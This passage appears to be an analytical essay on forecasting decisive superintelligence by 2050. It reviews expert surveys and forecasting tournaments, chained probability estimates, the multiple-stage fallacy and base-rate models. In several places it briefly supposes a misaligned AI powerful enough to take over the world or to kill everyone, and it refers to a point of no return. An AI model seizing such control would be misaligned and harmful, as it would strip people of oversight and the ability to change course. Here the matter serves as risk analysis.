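The tenth wave ran in June and July. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected rich countries to grow by 5 percent a year in 2050 if AI progressed rapidly by 2030, compared with about 2 percent a year over the past two decades. Experts gave only a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10 percent or more. They also expected American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100. These changes are large, but far smaller than the century of technology in one year that Scott Alexander describes. Many panellists who expect AGI by 2050 probably do not expect it to lead quickly to a superintelligence of that kind.

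The table gives the main figures. All of the dates are medians or 50 percent dates.

| Who and when | What had to happen | Answer | What the question leaves out about decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 170 respondents, 2012–13 | Machines do most professions as well as a typical human | 2040 | Who controls the machines, and any ability above the typical human's |
| AI Impacts, about 700 researchers, 2022 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2060 | Whether the machines or their owners gain power |
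| AI Impacts, 2,778 researchers, October 2023 | The same | 2047 | The same |
| AI Impacts, the same survey | Every occupation is automatable | 2116 | Who would direct an automated economy |
| Tournament superforecasters and AI experts, October 2022 | Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 20.5% and 46% by 2050 | Everything that happens after AGI |
| Samotsvety, January 2023 | AI passes a demanding Turing test | 63% by 2050 | Any power outside the test |
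| Metaculus, February 2026 | AI meets four conditions for AGI | 2033 | Superintelligence and its political effects |
| LEAP experts and superforecasters, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100 for both; if so, 2050 and 2047 | Whether AI goes far beyond professionals, and whether people can still change course |
| The same | AI in 2040 ranks at level 9 or level 10 | 24% and 11%; superforecasters 23% and 8.5% | Who directs the change, whether it is reversible, and the 2040s |

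None of these questions requires a system to have power that others cannot take back. A reader of AI Impacts' summary of the 2023 survey argued that dates for full automation are not much use for predicting decisive strategic advantage, because an AI could kill everyone before it could do every human job. AGI dates are still relevant evidence, because most routes to decisive superintelligence pass through something like AGI, but AGI could arrive well before a decisive system or slightly after one.

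### How the forecasts have turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known answers. Four of them concerned AI, and progress was faster than most participants had expected on all four. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
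|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

This is a poor result for both groups, and worse for the superforecasters. But all four outcomes depended on the unexpectedly rapid improvement of large language models, so they provide less evidence than four independent tests would. The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to be removing at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually were. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were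 about equally accurate.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, checked more recent forecasts in October 2026. He had joined LEAP in August 2025, so he could compare his own answers with those of the other panellists. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI researchers underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Someone who assumed that whatever the leaders promised within six months would take six to eighteen months would have forecast well.

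Todd's own forecasts were faster than most, but AI improved faster still. He predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. The best score was already 40 percent at the end of 2025 and reached 94 percent by September 2026. On the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro, he predicted 23 percent by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53 percent by the end of 2025. He was unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between that trend and the older, slower one. He also misread the shape of the curve. A rise from 2 to 4 percent on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20 percent, because both are doublings.

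Superforecasters also underestimated AI companies' revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's figures the two companies had passed $100 billion in July. Todd had guessed $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year, which now looks too high. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. The record therefore supports earlier dates for capabilities more strongly than earlier dates for control of the economy. This difference matters because decisive superintelligence requires power in the world as well as high scores.

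The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 AI Impacts survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) came closer. In its first wave, the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd had given a 7 percent chance that it would happen by December 2027.

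Forecasters do not always underestimate AI progress, and they can evidently predict it fairly well over a single year when they start from recent scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results on five benchmarks. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. For OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, forecasters expected 60 percent and AI reached 72.6. The one large miss was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the forecast was 20 points too low.

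How accurate a forecast looks depends on when someone checks it. In 2016, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school essay or folding laundry. About six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged that the researchers had, overall, got the pace just right. But by 2026, AI had advanced further in mathematics than that verdict would have led readers to expect.

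LEAP's eighth wave may already be out of date too. Its median expert predicted that the longest software task AI could complete with 80 percent reliability would be 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. Panellists also answered before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution and before METR concluded that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Many would probably now give an earlier date than 2050. The AI Futures Project, for example, revised its forecasts in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027.

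### Why a short-range record is weak evidence about 2050

Forecasters have shown skill over short periods. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions on four platforms. The crowd's probabilities generally matched how often events happened, though they were systematically biased on some highly consequential subjects. The forecasts covered periods from hours to years, and nobody has a comparable collection of forecasts made 25 years ahead.

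Good short-term forecasters often succeed by assuming that little will change. In the 2022 tournament, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Those rules work well for a year or two because most things change slowly. Over decades, small differences in the assumed trend grow very large. Suppose one forecaster thinks some measure of AI ability doubles every six months and another thinks it doubles every eight. After one year, they predict increases of 4 times and 2.8 times, a difference that might be lost in measurement noise. After ten years, they predict increases of about a million times and 33,000 times.

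The tournament's organisers hoped to learn from short-range accuracy whose long-range views deserved more trust. But when they compared each person's score on the resolved questions with that person's estimates of various risks by 2100, the correlations were all close to zero. There is therefore no good way to use past scores to choose between the superforecasters' 20.5 percent and the experts' 46 percent, though both groups erred in the same direction about AI.

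More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom affirms that AGI exists. The AI experts gave this a 9 percent chance and the superforecasters gave it 1 percent, so if he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one. If he does not, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which would do little to settle which group was right about 2050.

Many people are also overconfident. Carlini (2025), a computer security researcher, asked visitors to his website to give ranges that they were 90 percent sure would contain the answers to questions about AI by 2027. On one question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no answer could fall within more than half of them. Responses to all his questions showed the same overconfidence, and forecasters who are too sure about 2027 have no good reason to make precise forecasts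 for 2050.

A forecast of decisive superintelligence also depends on politics, including whether a leading state uses its advantage and whether its rivals stop it. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, now of the AI Futures Project, published in 2021. The scenario's technical predictions held up well. Kokotajlo expected chatbots to develop into models that write notes to themselves and then into agents, and he gave a good estimate of the computing power of the largest training run in 2024. Most of his predictions about politics, geopolitics and culture failed. Nardo argues that those subjects will increasingly determine how AI turns out.

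### Asking for forecasts that nobody can score yet

Betting on 2050 is impractical, and so is waiting for the outcome to pay the most accurate forecasters, so the tournament used reciprocal scoring. Forecasters predict what another group of skilled forecasters will answer, and the organisers reward those who come closest. If a forecaster expects the others to think carefully and reach roughly the truth, the best strategy is to do the same.

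An obvious weakness of the method is that it rewards agreement. A superforecaster who thought AGI by 2050 was 60 percent likely but expected colleagues to say 20 percent would earn more by saying 20. During the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' answers to the question about Bostrom and AGI shrank by 42 percent. They may have persuaded one another or learned what the others were likely to say. The spread among the AI experts tripled, but there were only five of them, so one person changing their answer could have caused that.

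LEAP instead has its own panel judge the outcome later, so that a question such as "does AGI exist?" can have an answer even if people still argue about definitions. In the first wave, panellists predicted what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that progress had been "rapid". The average expert's answer was 23 percent, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* at first misreported this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. These are different, because someone who is certain that 23 of every 100 panellists will choose "rapid" thinks there is almost no chance that most of them will. The institute corrected its report after readers pointed this out. For the 2026 AGI question, panellists give the probability that more than half the panel will agree, which avoids the problem.

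Organisers can also collect panellists' explanations for their forecasts. Murphy and colleagues analysed 1.7 million words of these explanations and found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between people and half from each person's own uncertainty. Collecting more answers will give a better estimate of the average opinion, but it will not remove each expert's uncertainty.

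### What AI forecasters can add

AI systems have recently become good at forecasting. The specialised ones combine a language model with software that helps it gather information and work through a question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of the ten best specialised systems with ten professional forecasters from Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

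The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that several AI models had probably reached parity with superforecasters on its own test, ForecastBench. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who had doubted a year earlier that language models could compete, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that he has changed his mind. He now works with a company that makes such systems. Good Judgment, which sells human superforecasts, disputes the institute's claim. Its *Not So Fast* points out that ForecastBench compares new AI models with human forecasts collected once, in 2024. This objection to ForecastBench is fair, but it does not apply to Wilson's contest, in which people and machines answered the same new questions.

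Studies that test AI on past events are less trustworthy. *AI forecasting in 2026* (the review of eleven analyses) warns that information about the outcome can leak into such tests. A model may appear to predict an event that it read about in training.

AI forecasters may be most useful for long-range forecasts because they can answer, at low cost, a thousand related questions about how AI progress, chip supplies, treaties and wars affect one another, which a panel of experts cannot do. Their makers can check whether the answers are consistent, which would catch contradictions like the tournament's figures for economic growth by 2070 and 2100. These are conditional forecasts, or estimates of how likely one event is if another happens. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year ago AI did markedly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and that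 experts believe it is still worse than the best superforecasters.

Causes are even harder to identify. If war and rapid AI progress tend to occur together, a forecaster has to work out whether one causes the other or whether rivalry between states causes both. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI on Freeciv, a computer strategy game about the growth of civilisations, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens, which they cannot do with real history.

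AI forecasters also have no track record over decades, and so far they have tended to underestimate AI, as human forecasters have. According to Alexander, some experts do not think this is a special problem, since even good forecasters are sometimes wrong. But in the summer of 2026, the top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, months before OpenAI announced a solution to one.

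## How does a forecaster arrive at roughly one in three?

No survey has asked for the probability of decisive superintelligence by 2050, so forecasters usually divide the event into steps, estimate the chance of each and multiply. This can easily produce one in three, but slightly different estimates, which many people would find just as reasonable, produce one in five or one in two.

### The chain

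Three things have to happen by the end of 2050. AGI must arrive, superintelligence must follow, and the superintelligence must become decisive. In symbols:

P(decisive by 2050) = P(AGI) × P(superintelligence | AGI) × P(decisive | superintelligence)

The vertical bar means "given", so the second factor is the chance of superintelligence if AGI has already arrived. This is usually higher than the chance estimated without assuming AGI.

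This short form hides the effect of dates. AGI in 2030 would leave twenty years for the remaining steps, and AGI in 2049 would leave one. A more exact form takes each possible year of AGI separately:

P(decisive by 2050) = Σ P(AGI arrives in year t) × P(gap ≤ 2050 − t | AGI in year t)

The gap is the number of years between AGI and decisive superintelligence, and Σ means that the forecaster adds up the results for every year t up to 2050. Suppose two forecasters both give AGI an 80 percent chance by 2050. Both also see a 30 percent chance that the gap is at most five years and a 70 percent chance that it is at most twenty. The first expects any such AGI in about 2030, which leaves twenty years, so the chance of decisive superintelligence by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 percent. The second expects it in about 2045, which leaves only five years, and gets 0.8 × 0.3, or 24 percent.

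### An invented example

As an illustration, a forecaster might give AGI by 2050 an 80 percent chance, superintelligence a 65 percent chance if AGI arrives, and decisiveness a 65 percent chance if superintelligence arrives. The product is 0.8 × 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.34, or about one in three. The table shows the result of moving one factor by ten percentage points.

| Factor changed | Ten points lower | Ten points higher |
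|---|---|---|
| AGI (80%) | 30% | 38% |
| Superintelligence given AGI (65%) | 29% | 39% |
| Decisiveness given superintelligence (65%) | 29% | 39% |
| All three | 21% | 51% |

Few people could explain why they chose 65 percent rather than 75 for one of these steps. Someone slightly more optimistic about AI progress in general will probably raise all three probabilities, which is enough to move the final estimate from one in three to one in two.

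Two people can also reach the same forecast for opposite reasons. One might be nearly sure that AGI will arrive by 2050 but doubt that anyone will gain lasting control through superintelligence (0.95 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.34). The other might doubt that AGI will arrive by then but expect superintelligence, if it is built, to give someone lasting control (0.4 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.34). If AGI arrived in 2028 and neither person changed their other two estimates, the first person's forecast would rise to 36 percent and the second's to 86 percent.

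A forecaster can check the chain by working out what it implies about the other 66 percent. In the invented example, there is a 20 percent chance of no AGI by 2050, a 28 percent chance of AI that reaches human level but does not go far beyond it, and an 18 percent chance of superintelligence that is not decisive. A forecaster who thinks 28 percent is too high should raise the second factor.

### What the expert panel's answers imply

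The first factor, the chance of AGI by 2050, can come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The experts' median answers in its spring 2026 survey imply about 40 percent (80 percent before 2100, with half of that probability falling by 2050). For an overall forecast of one in three, the remaining steps must have a combined probability of about 83 percent (0.333 / 0.4).

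That is a demanding requirement, because many of the AGI dates are late. The experts' lower quartile was 2039, so about 20 of the 40 percentage points fall by 2039 and the other 20 between 2040 and 2050. AGI that arrived in the later period would leave about five years on average for decisive superintelligence to follow by 2050. Even if every AGI that arrived by 2039 led to decisive superintelligence in time, two-thirds of the later ones would also have to do so.

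AI researchers have given much longer estimates for a similar gap. According to *2022 AI expert survey results*, the median respondent gave a 60 percent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within thirty years of human-level AI. That survey is four years old, and many researchers would probably give shorter estimates now, but the panel's AGI dates lead to one in three only if the forecaster expects a fast transition from AGI to superintelligence.

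The figure of 40 percent is approximate, because the product of two medians need not equal the median of the products. Suppose three experts give AGI before 2100 chances of 90, 80 and 30 percent, and give it chances of 90, 20 and 50 percent of coming by 2050 if it comes before 2100. The medians are 80 and 50 percent, just like the panel's, and their product is 40 percent. But the three experts' own probabilities of AGI by 2050 are 81, 16 and 15 percent, with a median of 16. Other sets of answers with the same medians would give a result above 40 percent, so a forecaster needs the individual answers to tell whether 40 percent is too high or too low.

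Larger models have the same problem. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) explains that running its model with every input set to its median sometimes gives a significantly different date from the median of many simulations with randomly drawn inputs.

Adding medians can go wrong too, especially when different people answered the questions. In October 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected the first "weakly general" AI in September 2027 and a gap of 28 months between weak AGI and superintelligence. Adding the two gives January 2030 for superintelligence. But the site's median for the first general AI, a harder standard than weak AGI, was November 2030, which would mean superintelligence arrived ten months before general AI. About 1,800 people had forecast the date of weak AGI, but only 357 had forecast the gap.

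### Alexander's dates

Scott Alexander has published enough numbers for the more exact formula. In June 2026, on Astral Codex Ten, he defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, and gave it a 25 percent chance by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. For the gap between AGI and an AI that could advance technology by a century in one year, he gave a 25 percent chance of less than two years, 50 percent of less than ten and 75 percent of less than fifty.

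He expects AGI fairly soon mainly because AI is in a sense already smart enough, since it can answer questions in quantum physics. Its remaining faults, such as confusion and a poor grasp of its own situation, seem to him to be shrinking about as fast as time horizons are growing. He allows for a long gap after AGI because people normally have to tinker with one generation of technology before they can invent the next. If each generation takes more than a year to spread, no amount of intelligence will fit a century of progress into a year.

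Quartiles don't specify the full probability curve, so the calculation needs some assumptions. The table below uses the end of the year for each AGI date and spreads each quarter of the probability evenly between the dates. After 2045, the probability that AGI has arrived rises by one percentage point a year. The table also spreads the probabilities for the gap evenly within each range (zero to two years, two to ten, and ten to fifty) and treats the gap as independent of the date of AGI.

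| When AGI arrives | Chance | Years left before 2051 | Chance that the gap closes in time | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to 2027 | 25% | 23 to 24.5 | 59% | 14.6 points |
| 2028–2034 | 25% | 16 to 23 | 56% | 14.0 points |
| 2035–2045 | 25% | 5 to 16 | 47% | 11.9 points |
| 2046–2050 | 5% | 0 to 5 | 23% | 1.1 points |
| After 2050 or never | 20% | None | 0% | 0 points |
| Total | 100% | | | 42% |

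The even spread between ten and fifty years is questionable because it makes a gap of 45 years as likely as one of 15. If the forecaster instead spreads the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that each doubling of the gap gets the same share, the total rises to 45 percent.

An AI that could advance technology that fast would not necessarily control anything. Alexander's point of no return is closer to decisiveness, and he gives similar numbers for it: a 25 percent chance that it comes within three years of AGI, 50 percent within ten and 75 percent within fifty. Applying the same method to these numbers gives 41 to 44 percent. Alexander describes his numbers as a hand-wavy attempt to multiply some of his others, so the small difference means little.

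In the most likely story in Alexander's post, AGI arrives in 2031, superintelligence follows in the late 2030s, and humanity passes the point of no return at about the same time or in the early 2040s. This probability is lower than that story might suggest because the single most likely story can still be less likely than all the slower ones put together. Much of the slower stories' probability comes from the 25 percent chance he gives to a gap longer than fifty years.

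Assuming independence probably makes the total too low. Alexander names self-improving AI as a reason to expect both early AGI and a short gap, and shortages of computing power as a reason to expect later AGI and a longer gap. If the earliest AGI always came with the shortest gap and the latest with the longest, the chance by 2050 would be about 53 percent.

Alexander's dates, however, assume no catastrophe such as a nuclear war and no international pause in AI research. In the same post, he gives about a 40 percent chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause before the point of no return. If every such pause lasted beyond 2050, the 42 to 45 percent would fall to 25 to 27 percent. That reduction is too large, because he thinks a good pause could gain twenty to fifty years but that the two countries might not need all of it. If a pause only halved the chance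 of arrival by 2050, the result would be 33 to 36 percent. Alexander has not done this calculation, but it is a fairly natural way to get from his published views to one in three.

Alexander's AGI dates affect the total more than the details of the method do. Using the panel's dates instead, while keeping his gap between AGI and century-in-a-year AI, gives a total of about 18 percent. This comparison is a little unfair to the panel, because its definition of AGI is more demanding than Alexander's and would leave a shorter gap.

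### Has anyone said one in three?

No published forecast seems to give a probability of one in three for this exact question. Respondents to the survey of 2012 and 2013 gave that figure for a different question: they thought there was about a one-in-three chance that advanced machine intelligence would turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity.

The philosopher Toby Ord took up one of the closest questions in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* in March 2026. He forecast when AI would be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and be powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned (had goals its makers did not intend). His median was 2038, and he was 80 percent confident that it would take between three and a hundred years. This gives roughly a 55 to 65 percent chance by 2050, depending on how one draws the curve between those points.

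Ord's range is wide because well-informed people still disagree. He argues that a narrow forecast would leave almost no chance that equally well-informed opponents see things more clearly, when they must be right about half the time. Many of those opponents also have wide ranges. Daniel Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI as good as the top human experts to arrive, but he gave only a 27 percent chance that it would exist by then, and more than a 10 percent chance that it would come after 2050. By July Ord's view had changed little. In the podcast *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he put transformative AI about a decade away and said AI self-improvement might not work.

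An AI that could take over if it were misaligned does not settle the future if people can direct it and still change course. Someone who accepted Ord's dates would reach one in three by giving such an AI, or its owners, about a 55 percent chance of becoming decisive by 2050. Someone who accepted the Metaculus forecasts would need a lower chance of decisiveness, because those forecasts give a three-quarters chance that superintelligence follows weak AGI within ten years, which makes superintelligence by 2050 very likely. If that likelihood is 85 percent, one in three requires a 39 percent chance of decisiveness. The few people who have forecast economic growth on Metaculus seem to doubt that AGI will quickly transform everything, since their median growth forecast for five years after AGI is 7.4 percent a year.

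### How chains go wrong

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the best-known warning against multiplying long chains of probabilities. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50 percent chance, and arrived at about 2 percent. By the following March Trump had passed four of them. Silver's method then implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put his chance at 74 percent, and he won the nomination. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky blames three habits: forecasters don't update their later estimates enough when they imagine the earlier stages going well, they overlook other routes to the same result, and they avoid probabilities close to 100 percent.

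Forecasters can easily forget to update in the three-step chain. Suppose there is an even chance that AI can take over most of its own research. If it can, the three factors are 95, 90 and 85 percent, and if it can't, they are 65, 40 and 45 percent. The averages are 80, 65 and 65 percent, as in the invented example, so a forecaster who forgets to update multiplies them and gets 34 percent. But the product is 73 percent in the first case and 12 percent in the second, which average to 42 percent. The arrival of AGI would be evidence that AI can do most of its own research, so the second and third factors should be 70 and 76 percent instead of 65.

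Forecasters are most likely to miss other routes to the same result when a step is defined narrowly. For example, a company could secretly build a very expensive superintelligence that would not count as AGI under the expert panel's definition. A 5 percent chance of a decisive system in the 60 percent of futures without agreed AGI by 2050 would add three percentage points to the total.

Reluctance to give high probabilities distorts a forecast most when it has many steps. Ten steps at 90 percent each give a combined probability of 35 percent, while ten at 80 percent give 11 percent. Someone who wants a claim to look unlikely can keep dividing it into steps until the product is tiny, without saying anything false about any one step. Listing many routes to an outcome can likewise make it look likely, since ten independent routes with a 5 percent chance each give a 40 percent chance that at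 least one succeeds.

Multiplying probabilities can still be sound. In a reply to Yudkowsky, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, the forecasting study that identified the first superforecasters, recalled that its best forecasters broke questions into stages all the time. Others complained that the word "fallacy" lets critics dismiss a chain of probabilities without finding anything wrong with it.

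### A forecast below 1 percent

The best test case is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023). Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI. They entered the essay in a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, whose judges put AGI by 2043 at between 10 and 45 percent. The essay sets a high bar: AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour. It gives these probabilities for the ten steps, each assuming that the earlier ones succeed:

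| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGIs learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
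| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the charge of a multiple-stage fallacy. They reply that they chose generic steps to cover many routes and adjusted their estimates for later steps to assume success in the earlier ones. For example, they assume that a world on track for AGI builds chip factories and power plants much faster than today's world does.

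One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum argued, in the discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, that the steps can make up for one another. Better algorithms need fewer chips, so developers don't have to reach a fixed target in both. The critic compared the essay's method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above its average by requiring all five to be above average. For ordinary bell curves, that method gives one in 32, when the right answer is one half. Sanders replied that the essay multiplies conditional probabilities, which is the correct procedure. That answers a charge of treating the steps as independent, but it doesn't show that all the steps are necessary.

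The 16 percent for running costs depends heavily on the essay's estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ calculations a second. Elsewhere in the forum discussion, the critic tested this estimate against self-driving cars. If driving uses only 1 percent of the brain, the estimate implies that it needs at least 10¹⁸ calculations a second, but existing self-driving cars use about 10¹⁴. Sanders called this an excellent argument, but noted that the cars generalised to new places much less well than human drivers. He also conceded that the essay should have modelled how quickly AGI's need for computing power would fall.

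Another commenter noticed that the essay includes five ways events could slow AI down and none that could speed it up. Three possible accelerators are a race between countries, a boom in investment, and an expensive early AGI that makes key discoveries. Giving each a 5 percent chance of putting the world back on track raises the total from 0.4 percent to about 14 percent. The authors agreed that this was reasonable and led to much higher numbers. The 14 percent is no better founded than the original figure, since nearly all of it comes from three guesses of 5 percent, but it shows that the result depends on which kinds of surprise a forecaster lists.

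The same commenter pointed out that the 30 percent risk of derailment by war relied on the concentration of chip production in Taiwan. By that point in the chain, chip production has already grown massively, so Taiwan should matter less. One of the authors agreed that they might have anchored too much on where factories are today, a kind of error they had explicitly warned against.

More than three years later, the step for algorithms looks too pessimistic. Metaculus forecasters now give a 75 percent chance that general AI will exist by October 2036, seven years before the essay's deadline, although their definition does not require it to be cheap. The doubt about learning has held up better. Sanders argued that AI learns quickly when a computer can simulate the task and score the result, as in Go, and slowly when it needs feedback from the real world, as in driving or teaching children to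 swim. METR's November results on open-ended work fit this pattern.

Decisive superintelligence does not require all ten steps. A system that gave its owners lasting control could cost far more than $25 an hour, and there might be only a few copies of it. It might eventually need robots, but they would not have to be cheap enough to replace the world's cleaners and builders. If a forecaster keeps only the algorithms step and the five possible derailments, the essay's numbers give 23 percent, or 34 percent if the probability for algorithms is raised to 90 percent. Both figures are estimates of the chance of having AGI algorithms by 2043 without a derailment. The forecaster would still have to multiply by the chance that such an AI becomes a decisive superintelligence, then allow for the seven years from 2043 to 2050.

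## What do base rates and computing-power models imply?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders divided the development of AGI into ten steps, which required a judgement about each one. Two other methods require far fewer judgements and use almost no detail about current AI systems. One uses the success rate of comparable projects. The other estimates how much computing power AGI would need and when somebody could afford it.

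### One in three as a yearly rate

The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. A one-in-three chance over the 24 years from 2027 to 2050 leaves a two-in-three chance of getting through all of them without the event. If the hazard rate h is the same every year, then

(1 − h)²⁴ = 2/3, so h ≈ 1.7%

Dividing 33 percent by 24 gives 1.4 percent a year, which is too low. Each year's chance applies only to futures in which the event has not yet happened, so 1.4 percent a year adds up to about 29 percent over 24 years.

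The resources going into AI are growing very fast, which weakens the case for a constant hazard rate, since that assumes nothing relevant changes from year to year. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the total computing power of the AI chips that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. If new computing power makes discoveries more likely, the hazard rate should be high while computing power is growing fast and fall once that growth slows. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) projected that the slowdown would begin about four years later.

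In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) put the chance of transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did) at 15 percent by 2030, 35 percent by 2036, 50 percent by 2040 and 60 percent by 2050. These figures imply a hazard rate of about 4 percent a year in the early 2030s, 6 percent in the late 2030s and 2 percent in the 2040s. She expected the drop because she thought spending could not keep rising so quickly for decades. One reader replied that the drop should be more gradual because nobody knows when spending will slow.

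How the annual rate changes over time affects what a forecaster should think later. A rate of 4 percent for ten years and zero afterwards gives one in three by 2050, as does a constant 1.7 percent. But if 2036 ended without a decisive superintelligence, a forecaster who had assumed the first pattern would put the remaining probability at zero, while one who had assumed the constant rate would still give 21 percent for the years to 2050.

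### Counting years without success

Tom Davidson developed a way to estimate the hazard rate for AGI in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began, and heard only once a year how much effort people were putting into AI and whether they had built AGI. He asked what this person should believe in 2021.

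The method treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. If the chance in the first year is 1/k, then after n years of failure the chance in the next year is 1/(n + k). The chance of failing for m more years is a product in which nearly everything cancels:

(n + k − 1)/(n + k) × (n + k)/(n + k + 1) × … = (n + k − 1)/(n + k + m − 1)

The chance of success within those m years is therefore m/(n + k + m − 1). At the end of 2026, n is 70, and m is 24 for a forecast to 2050.

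| First-year chance | Chance in the first ten years | Chance in 2027 | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 91% | 1.4% | 25% |
| 1/50 | 17% | 0.8% | 17% |
| 1/100 | 9% | 0.6% | 12% |
| 1/300 | 3% | 0.3% | 6% |
| 1/1000 | 1% | 0.1% | 2% |

The first row uses the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace used to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. It is a poor rule for AGI because it implies that researchers starting in 1956 had an even chance of succeeding within a year. Its results also depend on an arbitrary choice of how long each trial lasts. If each trial is a month instead of a year, the chance of success in the first ten years rises from 91 to 99 percent.

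This version of the method gives a probability below one in three, whatever first-year chance is assumed. The largest possible first-year chance gives 24/94, or about 26 percent, because the 24 years left make up about a quarter of the period from 1956 to 2050.

The formula also weakens the common argument that AGI must be far off because people have tried and failed for so long. If the chance of success in the first year was 1/300, or 0.33 percent, seventy years of failure lower the yearly chance only to 0.27 percent. Someone who gets a very low probability from the formula must have thought from the start that AGI would probably take centuries.

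### What does AGI resemble?

To choose the first-year chance, Davidson looked at reference classes, or groups of comparable cases. He considered the most relevant class to be ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed eleven successful examples, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list left out failures, his cautious estimate was a 25 percent chance of success in the first hundred years, which corresponds to a first-year chance of 1/300. A more optimistic estimate, a 50 percent chance within fifty years, corresponds to 1/50.

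Technologies that transform work and society are much rarer. Davidson assumed that there had been two in history and that they become more likely when technology advances faster, and so arrived at an upper limit of 1/130. He also used AI Impacts' finding that a notable open mathematical conjecture had about a 1/170 chance of being solved in any year. This was his best data, though he doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. AI Impacts also collected it before AI began to prove famous conjectures. He then checked that his method would not predict an absurd number of revolutions if applied to every transformative technology now under development. He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate, and called all of these arguments fairly weak.

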